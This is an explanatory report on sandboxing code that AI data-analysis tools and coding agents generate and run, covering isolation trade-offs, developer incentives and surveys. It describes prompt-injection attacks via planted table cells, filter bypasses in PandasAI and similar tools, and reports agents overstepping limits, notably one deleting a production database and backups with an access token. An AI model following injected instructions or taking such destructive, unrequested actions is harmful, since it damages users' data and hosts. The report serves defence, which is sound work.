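# Security and usability when sandboxing code that AI applications write and run

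## What happens when an AI application runs code it has just written

Many applications built on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer a question by writing a computer program and immediately running it. Data analysis is the typical case. A sales table may have a million rows, far more than a model can usefully read as text, but a six-line program can calculate the exact total. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists Databricks Genie, Snowflake Cortex and BigQuery among the commercial analytics platforms that can do this, along with several open-source frameworks. Coding agents, which write and change software for a developer, similarly write commands and run them on the developer's own machine.

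Generated code is a program that a language model writes during a request and the application runs immediately. It did not exist when the developer tested the application, and usually nobody reads it before it runs. A sandbox is an environment that limits what a running program can read, change, contact or use up. Running generated code in a sandbox protects the machine and the data around it, but it can slow the answer down, block things the program legitimately needs, and give the developer more to build and maintain. The sandbox needs to provide this protection without making the application so slow or awkward that developers leave the sandbox out.

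### One request, step by step

Suppose a sales manager uploads a file called `sales.csv` to an analysis tool and asks which region lost the most revenue between the third and fourth quarters. The application first assembles a prompt, the text it sends to the model. The prompt contains the question, the developer's instructions and a description of the table, often with a sample of its contents. LangChain, an open-source toolkit for building applications on language models, has a ready-made component for this, *create_pandas_dataframe_agent*, which by default copies the first five rows of the table into the prompt.

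The model replies with a script in Python, typically one that uses pandas, a Python library for working with tables:

```python
import pandas as pd                     # could import any installed library
sales = pd.read_csv("sales.csv")        # could open any file the application can
totals = sales.pivot_table(index="region", columns="quarter",
                           values="revenue", aggfunc="sum")
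change = totals["Q4"] - totals["Q3"]
print(change.sort_values().head(1))     # whatever it prints goes back to the model
```

The application extracts the script, which so far is only text, from the reply and passes it to a Python interpreter, the program that runs Python code. The application captures what the script prints, here the name of a region and a negative number. It sends this output back to the model, which turns it into a sentence for the manager, perhaps with a chart. If the script fails, for example because the column heading is "Region" with a capital letter, the application sends back the error message instead. The model then writes a corrected script and the application runs that too, so it may run several scripts to answer a single question.

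Some tools show the user the code as well as the answer. The agent in *A Multimodal Conversational Agent for Tabular Data Analysis* (2025) does this, so an analyst can check how the code produced a figure, but only after the script has run.

### What the script can reach

The simplest way for a Python application to run the script is in-process, which means passing it to the interpreter that is already running the application. A process is a running program together with its memory and permissions. The operating system grants permissions to the process as a whole and cannot distinguish a file request made by the generated script from one made by the developer's code. A generated program therefore gets the privileges of the environment that runs it, as *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) states in its study of models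 that write analysis code for electricity networks.

The host is the machine on which the sandbox runs, including its operating system, files and credentials. Without a sandbox, generated code runs directly on the host. The sales script opens one file and prints one line, but running it in-process does not restrict it to those actions.

| Within the script's reach | Why the application has it | What a bad script could do |
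|---|---|---|
| Files | It stores uploads, logs and its own code | Read another customer's upload; overwrite or delete data |
| Environment variables (settings that a program receives when it starts) | Developers often keep passwords and service keys there | Print the keys or send them elsewhere |
| Database credentials | It needs them to fetch data | Read or change tables that the user has no right to open |
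| Internal network | It exchanges data with other company servers | Contact services that the public internet cannot reach |

The harmless and harmful uses differ very little. The pandas function `read_csv` accepts web addresses as well as file names, so a script that uses only pandas can contact other machines. Database access is also often broader than it looks. Wang and colleagues point out that in many deployments the application connects through one shared account, which can read far more than most of its users are allowed to, and that the database cannot identify which user made a request.

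### Why an honest user does not make the code safe

Code that an AI application writes is untrusted even when the user, such as a manager who wants a sales figure, has no wish to harm the host. This is because the model that writes the code can make mistakes or follow someone else's instructions.

Generated code can do damage through ordinary error. *A Multimodal Conversational Agent for Tabular Data Analysis* warns that, without safeguards, such code could accidentally overwrite files, exhaust memory or leak private data. The best measurements of these accidents come from coding agents, not analysis tools. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave agents 150 harmless tasks and checked whether they finished each one and whether they did a particular kind of damage along the way. In one task, the user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another and can run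 repeatedly without adding them twice. An agent met this requirement by emptying the second file, which the user had never asked it to touch. On average, the agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the damage that the test looked for.

Chen and colleagues built the benchmark by rewording tasks until some agent both succeeded and did harm, then keeping the 150 best examples, so the 37% does not describe everyday work. The pattern still carries over to analysis tools, where a user who gets the right answer has no reason to look for the missing file.

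According to the founder's account in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, a coding agent at PocketOS, a maker of car-rental software, deleted the company's production database and backups in April 2026. The agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it encountered a mismatched credential, and it tried to fix the problem by deleting data with an access token, a string that works like a password. No attacker was involved, and the cloud provider later recovered the data. Because the deletion took a single request to an outside service, a sandbox would have helped only if it had blocked the agent's access to the token or the network.

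A related weakness of analysis tools, which no sandbox can prevent, is that they often calculate an answer when the data doesn't support one. In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) took answerable questions about spreadsheets and removed a necessary column or added contradictory values, so that no correct answer remained. A model earned full marks for declining or asking for clarification, and half marks for noticing the problem but answering anyway. The best of eight models, GPT-5.5, averaged 24%. The models mostly found some calculation that would run and ran it. A script that finishes without an error is therefore poor evidence that it did what the user wanted.

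Attackers can also use prompt injection, which is text, typed by a user or hidden in data, that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. When the attacker types it, the danger depends on whose machine runs the code. Someone who misuses a tool on their own laptop mostly endangers their own files. On a hosted service, the machine belongs to the provider and may hold other customers' data, and anyone who can type a question can try to make it run a program they choose.

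The hidden kind can occur even when the user is honest. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks in which somebody plants instructions in material that an application will later retrieve. These attacks work because a language model does not distinguish instructions from other text in its input, as Alt, Ibisch and colleagues (2023) explain in *Generative AI Models*, a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. If a supplier controls a comment field in one of the five rows that LangChain's component copies into the prompt, the supplier's text sits next to the manager's question when the model writes the script. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which describes a tool for analysing genetic sequences, identifies the same risk in the tool's design. The tool's prompts contain rows of the user's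 data, so a maliciously constructed file could lead to code execution.

Wang and colleagues attacked six working data agents, four open-source and two commercial, with inputs that included instructions planted in table cells and column comments. In most of their scenarios, an outside contributor supplies the data, and an honest analyst later triggers the attack by asking an ordinary question. Every agent was exploitable through at least five of the eight weaknesses they had identified. Isolation would address only some of these. The most prominent weakness was that agents chose between conflicting sources with no rule for which to believe, which produces wrong answers just as easily in a sandbox.

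People with something to gain already publish such text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) reports instructions aimed at AI systems on live web pages, about 70% of them in parts of the page that a browser does not display. The targets included search pipelines and hiring systems. This is good evidence that people plant instructions, but it provides little evidence of how often those instructions reach a tool that runs code.

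### The NVIDIA red team's case

The best-documented case in an analysis tool comes from NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems*, published by NVIDIA, describes a routine evaluation in which the team examined an internal analytics workflow. The workflow used PandasAI, an open-source library from Sinaptik AI, to turn questions into Python code and run it.

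PandasAI inspected each generated script before running it, refused certain imports and kept a list of permitted libraries. But the permitted libraries themselves import others, and a script could reach dangerous functions through them. The team showed that a crafted question could lead the model to write code that passed the inspection and then ran arbitrary commands, with no further defence to stop it. CERT Coordination Center's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025) attributes the flaw to PandasAI implicitly trusting whatever code the model produced and running it within its own process. The flaw affects version 2.4.3 and earlier, and is listed as CVE-2024-12366 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-12366* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity at 9.8 out of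 10.

The repair took a long time. An outside researcher publicly reported the initial issue in April 2023. NVIDIA reported further problems in June 2024, and the maintainers released a first set of mitigations in July. In November they confirmed that these blocked the original demonstration, but five days later NVIDIA sent an updated one that bypassed the mitigations. By the time the CERT Coordination Center published the flaw in February 2025, PandasAI had added a setting with three security levels, an extra check in which a language model judges whether the code is safe, and an optional sandbox. The sandbox runs the code in a container, a packaged environment that has its own view of files and processes but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. NVIDIA considers the language model check open to further bypasses and treats the sandbox as the structural fix.

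An optional sandbox protects only those who turn it on. Eric-b (2026) reports in *Sinaptik AI PandasAI >= 3.0.0 Code Injection (CWE-94)*, a submission to the vulnerability database VulDB, that version 3 of PandasAI stopped inspecting scripts as part of the move to containers but never made the container the default. A developer who kept the standard settings would then have had neither protection. PandasAI's own documentation, *Privacy & Security*, supports the claim about the default, since the developer has to install, start and pass in the sandbox explicitly. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4998* (2026) lists the resulting flaw for versions up to 3.0.0 and records that the vendor did not respond to the disclosure.

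Langflow, a tool for assembling AI workflows, had a similar failure. LangChain's table component runs model-written Python only if the developer sets an option named `allow_dangerous_code`, and its documentation calls for a sandbox. NVD's *CVE-2026-27966 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, explains that Langflow's component for CSV files had that option permanently switched on. Attackers could therefore use prompt injection to run commands on the server until version 1.8.0 fixed the fault. The option was meant to make each developer decide whether to allow such code, but Langflow made that decision for everyone who used its component. LangChain no longer maintains the package that contains its table component.

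### What counts as an isolation boundary

PandasAI's inspection of scripts was a filter that tried to detect harmful code before it ran. Any harmful code it missed could do anything the process could. An isolation boundary is the layer that generated code would have to break to reach the host or another user's data. It restricts the code as it runs, whether or not anyone has recognised the code as harmful.

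Developers can take several sensible precautions without creating a security boundary. *SeqMaestro* checks the structure of each generated function, permits only a short list of imports, and runs the code with a reduced set of built-in functions. According to the paper, these measures make accidental or casual misuse difficult, but only isolating the process would stop a patient adversary, and *SeqMaestro* does not do this. The power-network study stops its generated code after 60 seconds and redirects file output to a separate working directory. It states that this is not a security boundary, since the code runs with the same interpreter privileges as the test program, and it recommends a container or virtual machine with network access off by default. A time limit is still useful for stopping a script that never ends, but a script can read a password in well under a second.

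The definition mentions other users because a boundary around the host alone may leave them exposed. If every customer's code runs in one shared sandbox, one customer's script could read another's upload even if the host is safe. NVIDIA therefore asks for each execution to be isolated, so that damage stays within a single session or user. Containers, virtual machines and other boundaries differ in strength and overhead, but with any of them, designers have to determine what hostile code could still access.

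### Two kinds of usability

Usability here means different things for end users and developers. For end users, it means speed and working features, such as a chart that appears quickly, an uploaded file that opens, and access to the library an analysis needs. For developers, it depends on how much work it takes to set up the sandbox, keep it up to date, and find out why a script that ran outside it fails inside.

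The planning-software company Pigment (2026) considered both end users and developers when it built a sandbox for its own agents. It required that the sandbox have minimal effect on performance, for the benefit of end users. To help developers, it also required that the same solution work on their local setups and in production, which run on different container systems. PandasAI's sandbox inconveniences both groups. Developers must install an additional package and keep the container software Docker running. The sandbox works entirely offline, so an end user who asks for sales converted at today's exchange rate will get an error unless the application fetches the rate some other way.

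Security and usability can also look better or worse than they are when a tool fails to work. Of the six systems that Wang and colleagues attacked, DataInterpreter seemed less exposed than the others, mainly because it often failed to connect the task to the database, so the attacks never reached their target.

Restricting what generated code can reach and strengthening the boundary around it make the host and other users safer, but the end user may wait longer or lose features, and the developer has more work. The developer can often prevent these delays and lost features by doing more of that work, for instance by fetching the exchange rate outside the sandbox and passing it in with the table. Some limits don't affect the end user at all. The sales script needs only one file and pandas, so the manager would get the same answer if the script couldn't reach the environment variables, the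 database password or the network.

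## Why developers settle for weaker isolation

Passing an exchange rate into the sandbox along with the table is a small job, but a developer who adds a sandbox has many such jobs to do, all of them unnecessary if generated code runs in the application's own process. The developer has to do this work right away, while the accident or attack that the sandbox guards against may never happen.

### What a sandbox costs the developer

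Missing packages are a common problem. A package is a bundle of ready-made code, such as pandas, that a script can import. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, tested 51 applications and found two that ran generated code in the user's browser instead of on the provider's server. Both used Pyodide, a version of Python built on WebAssembly. WebAssembly is a portable code format, and the engine that runs it lets a program use only the functions it has been given. This setup protected the server, but Pyodide supported only some third-party packages at the time, and a model may well write a script that imports an unsupported one.

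Hugging Face's smolagents, an open-source library for agents that act by writing Python, has a built-in interpreter that refuses any import that isn't on its allowlist. The quickest way for developers to stop the resulting errors is to add to the list. *Autonomous AI Agents*, by the security consultancy NCC Group, advises against this because it can lead to serious vulnerabilities. It recommends writing a separate, restricted tool for each service the agent needs, which is safer but takes longer.

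The easiest way to give sandboxed code access to local files tends to expose too much. CrewAI, an open-source framework for building teams of agents, used to offer a tool that ran generated code in a container. The tool's documentation, CrewAI's *CodeInterpreterTool*, warns that the container could access the entire current working directory, which might include sensitive files. The tool also installed any libraries the agent requested. Downloading a library normally requires a network connection, which a script can also use to send data out. In *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, Shen, Dai and colleagues studied 221 vulnerabilities in 50 popular agent applications and concluded that there is no agreement on how much access a container should have, including whether it should connect to the internet.

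Analysis tools also need to keep state, meaning the variables and loaded data from earlier steps. The sales manager may ask about regions and then want the same figures by month, and the second script will probably rely on the table still being in memory. The interpreter built into smolagents keeps variables between runs. The tool that connects CrewAI to E2B, a cloud sandbox service, creates and closes a new sandbox for every call unless the developer turns on a persistent mode.

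Moving data in and out of a sandbox also causes trouble. According to Hugging Face's *Python code executors*, the remote sandboxes that smolagents supports exchange data as JSON, a plain text format, and raise an error when an object can't be converted to it. The `allow_pickle` option avoids these errors by switching to pickle, a Python format that can run code when a program loads it. Hugging Face warns developers to use the option only if they fully trust the sandbox. Developers who isolate code because it is untrusted have no grounds for that trust, but turning on the option gets their feature working again.

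Delay affects the end user more directly. AutoGPT, an early autonomous agent, started a separate container each time it ran code. Liu and colleagues describe this as a significant loss of efficiency, though they give no timings. With Pyodide, the user waits on the first visit, when the browser may have to download a Python interpreter and its packages. An analysis tool often runs several scripts to answer one question, so a delay that recurs with each run adds up.

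Setup takes more of the developer's time than any single restriction. Running code in-process needs no setup, and Hugging Face acknowledges that its more secure options come "at a higher setup cost". In early 2025, developers who followed its guide, *Secure code execution*, to use a container had to install Docker, write a file describing the container's contents, and write their own code to start the container, pass scripts to it and clean up afterwards. E2B required an account, an extra package and a key. A one-line option made E2B simple for a single agent, but it did not yet work for several agents working together. For those, the developer had to move the whole application into the sandbox, including the access token for the model service, which the generated code could then reach.

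A sandbox that works on a developer's laptop may not be available on the production server. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) examined the source code of eleven agents, most of them for coding. One of them, OpenAI's Codex CLI, contains three different sandboxes because Linux, macOS and Windows each restrict programs in their own way. A developer who builds a similar tool on a Mac and deploys it on Linux would be testing a different sandbox from the one used in production.

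Isolation also uses computing capacity. Smolagents requests 4,096 megabytes of memory by default for a sandbox from Blaxel, another cloud service, so sandboxes for a thousand simultaneous users would need about four terabytes if each used its full allocation. Shen and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to create a container for every session in a service with millions of users. A provider could save money by having customers share containers, but a shared container doesn't isolate those customers from each other.

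Developers working to deadlines tend to choose whatever takes the fewest changes. Shen and colleagues found that developers most often repaired vulnerabilities by filtering inputs. They attribute this to the time it saves, since a filter needs a few extra conditions, while isolation can mean rearranging the application. Liu and colleagues similarly attribute weak protection to rapid development. Both teams inferred these explanations from code and public comments, and neither interviewed developers about their schedules.

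### Who pays and who benefits

Research on usable security, the study of how people deal with security measures in practice, gives a reason to expect developers to choose weaker isolation when stronger isolation takes more effort. In *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham proposed that employees will put up with only a limited amount of effort for security and stop complying when more is demanded. Herley, in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), argued that users who ignore security advice often act rationally, because following it takes everyone effort every day while only a few would ever have suffered the attack. Green and Smith extended the discussion to programmers in *Developers Are Not the Enemy!* (2016). Most developers are not security specialists, so tools that are hard to use safely will lead to insecure software even when the developers mean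 well.

All three works predate applications that run generated code, but their reasoning also applies to these applications. The developer of an analysis tool is responsible for making it answer questions. A manager gets the same chart with or without a working sandbox, so the developer has no visible result to show for adding one, but if the sandbox blocks a package, someone complains the same day. If something goes wrong without a sandbox, the harm may fall on customers whose files were on the server rather than on the developer.

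The separation is even wider for people who maintain open-source frameworks, because other companies run the servers. Shen and colleagues collected maintainers' replies to vulnerability reports. A Langflow developer saw no point in securing a component that ran Python, because even with a sandbox "there are too many ways to escape it". The developer also held that administrators should not let their clients run code. A developer of LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data, replied that those who build on its database tools must understand the risks and use the tools safely. Shen and colleagues doubt that the people left with this responsibility know enough to handle it.

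The Langflow argument is weak because a sandbox that an expert could break still stops accidental deletions and unskilled attacks, which in-process execution lets through. A developer of MetaGPT, an agent that writes and tests software, objected more reasonably that "there is always a tradeoff between security and functionality". MetaGPT may need to test a disk-cleaning program, and a rule against deleting files would prevent that. A disposable container avoids this problem with filters, because the program can delete every file it finds there without affecting the host.

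Maintainers generally take vulnerabilities seriously. They fixed or mitigated 133 of the 221 vulnerabilities within 60 days, and the median time for those they addressed was 11 days. They left 62 unaddressed, including ten where they replied to the report but did nothing further. Most of those ten involved model output going straight into a tool, which is hard to fix without removing a feature.

### Filters

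A quick fix to LangChain's PALChain turned into a long series of fixes. This component solved arithmetic and logic problems by running Python that a model had written, at first with no checks. After a researcher reported the danger in 2023, LangChain's developers blocked certain imports and functions. Researchers found other ways to reach the same functions, and more emerged after the developers blocked those. Shen and colleagues quote a LangChain developer conceding that such filters are "impossible to guarantee". Allowing only a short list of safe operations would have been more secure, but it would have defeated the purpose of a component meant for any calculation.

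Of the 159 vulnerabilities that maintainers in the study tried to fix, they used filtering for 93 and an isolated environment for two. These counts exaggerate how much maintainers neglect sandboxes, because many of the vulnerabilities were faults that a sandbox would not fix, such as missing access checks. Attackers could still exploit 43 vulnerabilities after the attempted repair, and in 24 of these cases the maintainers had used a filter with gaps in it.

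Smolagents has a more careful design. Its interpreter works through a script one operation at a time, refuses any operation its developers have not defined, and limits how many operations the script can run. The early-2025 guide stated that generated code ran in the user's own environment by default, with this interpreter as a first layer of security. Hugging Face reported that it had never observed any damage, but described the approach as "certainly not watertight". NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail* records a later flaw in version 1.14.0 that let scripts use allowlisted modules and functions to run arbitrary code on the host. The current documentation states that the interpreter "is not a security sandbox" and directs developers with untrusted code to the remote options.

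### Flags and labels

Another compromise is to keep the risky feature but make the developer accept the risk. LangChain's `allow_dangerous_code` does this, and so did `unsafe_mode` in CrewAI's tool, which ran code directly on the host and was off by default. Flags like these have an advantage over a warning in the documentation, because a colleague reviewing the code can search for them and see the decision. However, the person who sets the flag may not be the one at risk, as happened when Langflow set LangChain's flag for all of its users.

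Maintainers can also relabel the feature as experimental. LangChain eventually moved PALChain into a package called `langchain-experimental` and, in its announcement, invited contributors to share ideas there without worrying that anyone would mistake them for production-ready code. LlamaIndex took the same approach. The label informs developers who read it but doesn't restrict the code. Shen and colleagues found that in 17 of the 43 failed repairs, maintainers had relied only on a warning or a move of this kind.

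### Defaults in eleven agents

A sandbox that ships with a tool may still be switched off, as in version 3 of PandasAI. The broadest comparison of what tools provide comes from Barbaste and colleagues, who studied releases from July 2026. It mostly concerns coding agents, which work on a developer's own files and therefore have more reason than an analysis tool to reach outside a sandbox. Seven of the eleven illustrate the range:

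| Agent | Isolation by the operating system | Other controls on commands |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | Built in for Linux, macOS and Windows | Rules for commands; a model that reviews risky ones |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Built in for several platforms | Four approval modes, from read-only to approving everything |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Available if the user opts in | Three layers of permission checks |
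| Hermes (Nous Research) | None of its own; users can run commands in a separate environment such as a container | A 3,200-line module that checks commands |
| Pi | None of its own; users can add it through extensions | None on the built-in tools, which have all the user's permissions |
| Mistral Vibe (Mistral AI) | None | Permission patterns and questions to the user |
| OpenCode | None | Allows most actions inside the project; asks about access outside it |

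The study describes different kinds of protection for the other four. OpenHands rates the risk of each action, OpenClaw assigns permissions by role, Aider can ask the user to confirm, and Mini-SWE-Agent limits steps, cost and running time.

Operating-system sandboxes are among the largest features in the study, at thousands of lines of code. Hermes and OpenCode are among the larger programs but have no sandbox, because their developers worked on analysing commands instead. Barbaste and colleagues therefore call sandboxing a choice rather than a consequence of a program's size. For a small team, the choice may still depend on whether somebody else has already written the code. Claude Code's sandbox comes from a reusable package published by Anthropic, and Pi's users can add the same package.

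Pi's developers give a security reason for leaving isolation out. They write in their documentation that a partial sandbox inside the process "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". The histories of PandasAI and PALChain support this claim. But the argument applies only to weak sandboxes, so it doesn't justify running commands with all of the user's permissions when a container or virtual machine is available.

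### Fallback to a weaker mode

An application may fall back to weaker isolation when its preferred sandbox is unavailable. CrewAI's tool ran scripts in a Docker container if it could reach Docker, and otherwise in a restricted form of Python that blocked certain modules. CERT Coordination Center's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the list of blocked modules was incomplete, so a script could escape the restrictions and run arbitrary code. An attacker could use prompt injection to cause this whenever Docker was missing or had stopped.

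This failure is easy to overlook because the application keeps working. A developer might test with Docker on a laptop and then deploy to a server where the application cannot reach Docker. The sales manager would get the same answer from both. The tool did print which mode it had chosen, and CrewAI pointed out that its documentation described the fallback. The company also acknowledged that a "silent fallback" could leave code less isolated than users expected. If the tool had refused to run without Docker, the developer would have discovered the problem at once, but the manager would have had no answer until somebody fixed it.

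CrewAI learned of the flaws in January 2026. It first planned to extend the list of blocked modules, add clearer warnings and consider an option to refuse execution. By May it had removed the tool, including the Docker mode, and it now directs developers to outside services such as E2B and Modal. Removing the tool eliminated the unsafe fallback. It also means that developers must choose and connect a separate service to run code, which they could previously enable with a setting.

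### What researchers found when they looked for flaws

Scans of frameworks and applications show what these compromises led to. Many of the flaws have since been repaired, and the scans covered the open-source tools of their time. Liu and colleagues wrote a program that traces whether text from a user can reach a function that executes code. In eleven frameworks, mostly in versions from 2023, they found 20 vulnerabilities, 19 of which allowed an attacker to run code. AutoGPT had functions that executed code, but they counted no vulnerability there because the code ran in a container. However, other researchers had already found that code inside it could change the container's configuration and escape.

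The team then attacked the 51 applications. They had chosen 24 because their public source code used functions already known to be vulnerable, and had found the other 27 by searching app markets by keyword. They succeeded against 17, and in 14 of these they could take lasting control of the server. Four gave them the highest level of privilege on the machine. Because the sample was chosen for suspected weakness, the success rate of one in three is not an estimate for all applications. The sample also included 13 applications that malfunctioned and ten that could not run code. Without those, the attacks succeeded against 17 of 28. Only the two applications that used Pyodide had an identifiable protection against malicious code.

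In *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 20 widely used open-source agents that offered a web service. Their program had a language model write requests aimed at particular functions, kept those that came closest to a dangerous operation, and altered them until the operation ran. It found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 of the agents, and 23 were added to the public vulnerability catalogue. According to the paper, even if the whole agent runs inside a container, an attacker who can run code there can still steal the key to the model service or delete data from a connected database.

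Later scans suggest that the problem persists, although they cover a wider range of faults. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported suspicious paths from prompts to sensitive operations in 75 open-source repositories, but developers had confirmed only seven vulnerabilities and fixed five. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* looked for requests that make an agent use up its computing resources, and found 36 vulnerabilities in 16 of 20 agents. Filters aimed at dangerous functions would miss many such requests, because a large enough ordinary calculation can exhaust memory. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) collected 116 known flaws in systems built on language models and the software around them.

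### When weak isolation is reasonable

Some developers are right not to use a sandbox. Suppose a researcher is analysing readings from their own laboratory sensor. They work alone on a rented virtual machine that holds nothing of value except a copy of the readings, and they will delete it that evening. A bad script could waste an afternoon. Running the script in a container there would add work and protect very little, because the virtual machine already separates the code from everything the researcher cares about. Barbaste and colleagues make a comparable judgement about Mini-SWE-Agent, whose limits on steps and cost they consider sufficient for running benchmarks but inadequate for production.

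This case depends on the machine being disposable. A personal laptop holds years of files and saved passwords, so having only one user does not make it safe. Even a rented machine usually stores the key to the model service, and if it is on a company network, a script may be able to contact other servers. The researcher can reduce these risks by using a key with a low spending limit and a machine outside the company network.

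The data also has to be the user's own, in the strict sense that no outsider wrote any of it. Hugging Face reasoned in an early-2025 guide that targeted malicious code would require someone to have tampered with the model, which is unlikely with a well-known model from a trusted provider. This reasoning leaves out instructions hidden in data. The researcher's sensor readings are numbers from their own equipment, but a customer survey or a folder of invoices contains text that strangers wrote. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) cites EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw that meant a specially written email could make Microsoft Copilot leak sensitive data without the recipient doing anything.

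*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a database record that did nothing when it was added but could later make a chatbot tell a user that no jobs were available. Neither this example nor EchoLeak involved running generated code, but the attacks on data agents by Wang and colleagues followed the same pattern. Screening the data first is unreliable. Chhabra and colleagues report that attackers who adapted to the defences got past eight of them about half the time.

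The other common failure comes from prototypes whose code isn't updated when their circumstances change. A tool that was safe for one researcher becomes a hosted service when a colleague receives the link, and the colleague may upload confidential files. Liu, Deng and colleagues noted that some of the applications they tested were only experiments, yet anyone on the public internet could send them requests.

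Adding isolation at that point is harder than at the start. The prototype may rely on variables that stay in memory, packages installed by hand, and free access to the working directory. Each of these can break when the code moves into a sandbox, and by then people depend on the tool. Data analysis is one of the easier cases. Shen and colleagues single it out as suitable for containers because the code does not need to make lasting changes to the system, so the developer can discard the container after getting the answer.

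## What studies show about developers' awareness

Source code and vulnerability records rarely show why a developer ran generated code without a sandbox. The developer may never have considered using one, may have decided against it, or may wrongly believe that one is already in place. A clearer warning could help a developer who has never thought about isolation. It would add little for someone who has decided against it, and a developer who believes that a sandbox is running would see no reason to act on the warning.

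Nearly all the direct evidence on awareness comes from people who use coding agents. They decide how to protect their own machines, while the developer of an analysis tool decides for the tool's users and whoever runs the server.

### How many coding-agent users run a sandbox

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports a survey of 80 people. Prasakis ran it to learn what discouraged people from using existing sandboxes, before building SideKernel, a sandbox that runs coding agents on Mac computers in a microVM (a small, fast-starting virtual machine with its own kernel). Of the 68 respondents who used coding agents, 26 were using a sandbox, seven had used one and stopped, and 35 never had.

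Those 35 could choose several reasons from a list, and they gave 52 answers in total. Twenty-one had never considered a sandbox, and 11 knew of no good option. Nine thought the security benefit was not worth the effort for what they did, and seven considered the sandboxing built into their coding agent sufficient. Four had looked into it and found it too difficult. Someone could choose both "never considered it" and "not worth the effort", perhaps because they first thought about the question when they read it.

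Prasakis describes the survey as informal and warns against generalising from it. The respondents came from Prasakis's professional network, a startup community in Zurich, and online groups at Georgia Tech. A third of the 68 worked in cybersecurity, and only three were data or AI specialists. Prasakis therefore expects real use of sandboxes to be well below the 38% in the sample. However, the survey may have undercounted use among its respondents, because it counted all seven people who relied on built-in sandboxing as never having used a sandbox, although some of them may have had one running.

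Two larger surveys asked about limits of any kind on agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, and 53% reported restricting what their agents could access. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who went on to the questions about permissions, 50.5% said they set limits before an agent started work. These limits could be sandboxes or rules in the agent's own settings, so the rate of sandbox use may be lower than either figure. Neither survey used a random sample, and both relied on self-reports.

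### Developers who never considered isolation

Almost a third of the coding-agent users in Prasakis's survey (21 people) had never considered a sandbox. The sample leaned towards security specialists, so the share among ordinary developers may well be higher.

Some people start using an agent before they realise what it can do. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of how coding assistants affect security awareness, describes a participant who discovered during a coding session that the agent could run scripts on his computer. He found this alarming and said he would stop the agent and inspect what it had done if he saw any sign of a script he hadn't asked for. Several other participants already restricted their agents' permissions, but they had worked out how themselves, without formal guidance from their employers.

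Most users know that agents can cause harm. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 73% knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Most were very or extremely concerned about leaked secrets (68%), excessive permissions (64%) and unsafe commands (62%). But the team found no statistically significant link between people's levels of concern and the safeguards they used in any of the 80 combinations it tested. People who knew of an incident were more likely than others to approve an agent's actions without looking closely.

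Developers who were more concerned were more likely to have some privacy habits, such as removing sensitive details from prompts. They can delete a customer's name immediately, but have to find, install and learn a sandbox before it helps. This difference may explain why concern was linked to these habits but not to sandboxing, and it would fit with the 11 people in Prasakis's survey who knew of no good option. Employers may also impose safeguards on everyone, which would hide any link with personal concern. Wu and colleagues caution that some of their groups were small, so the lack of a link in the data doesn't prove that none exists.

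Habit seems to influence how much freedom developers give their agents. Wu and colleagues asked respondents to rate the autonomy they granted in 11 activities, including testing, planning and security work. Differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between activities for only 2%. If developers were judging the danger of each activity, the activity should have mattered more. But much of the variation remained unexplained, and some of it may reflect individual developers adjusting the autonomy they grant to particular tasks.

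Developers can also be careful about code without thinking about isolation. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 experienced developers working with agents and surveyed 99 more. All 13 kept some control over what the agent built. They reviewed its plans, read its changes, ran tests, and in two cases refused to let it install additional packages. Most of these checks are good at catching faulty software but less useful against a script that produces the right chart and also copies a password, because the theft doesn't show in the chart.

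Developers' discussions give some idea of how readily they think of isolation after something goes wrong. Akhond, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026), in *Impossible to hide secret*, studied Reddit posts from January 2023 to March 2026 about AI code editors such as Cursor. They used a language model to pick out 3,801 posts that might concern security or privacy, and two researchers read each one and kept 446. These posts had 6,280 comments. The team used a model to label the advice in the comments and checked the labels by hand. They found that 1,318 comments contained one or more practical suggestions.

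The team put 13% of the suggestions in a category called isolation, which combines two different measures. Of the 199 suggestions in it, 105 were to use a sandbox, such as a container or virtual machine. The other 94 were to run the language model on one's own computer. A local model keeps prompts away from an outside provider, but the code it writes has the same access to the host as any other generated code. Sandboxing alone therefore accounts for about 7% of the suggestions:

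| Advice | Suggestions |
|---|---|
| Change the editor's settings to restrict what the AI can do | 345 |
| Review the code by hand | 239 |
| Use version control, so that changes can be undone | 232 |
| Keep secrets and sensitive files away from the AI | 143 |
| Use a sandbox | 105 |

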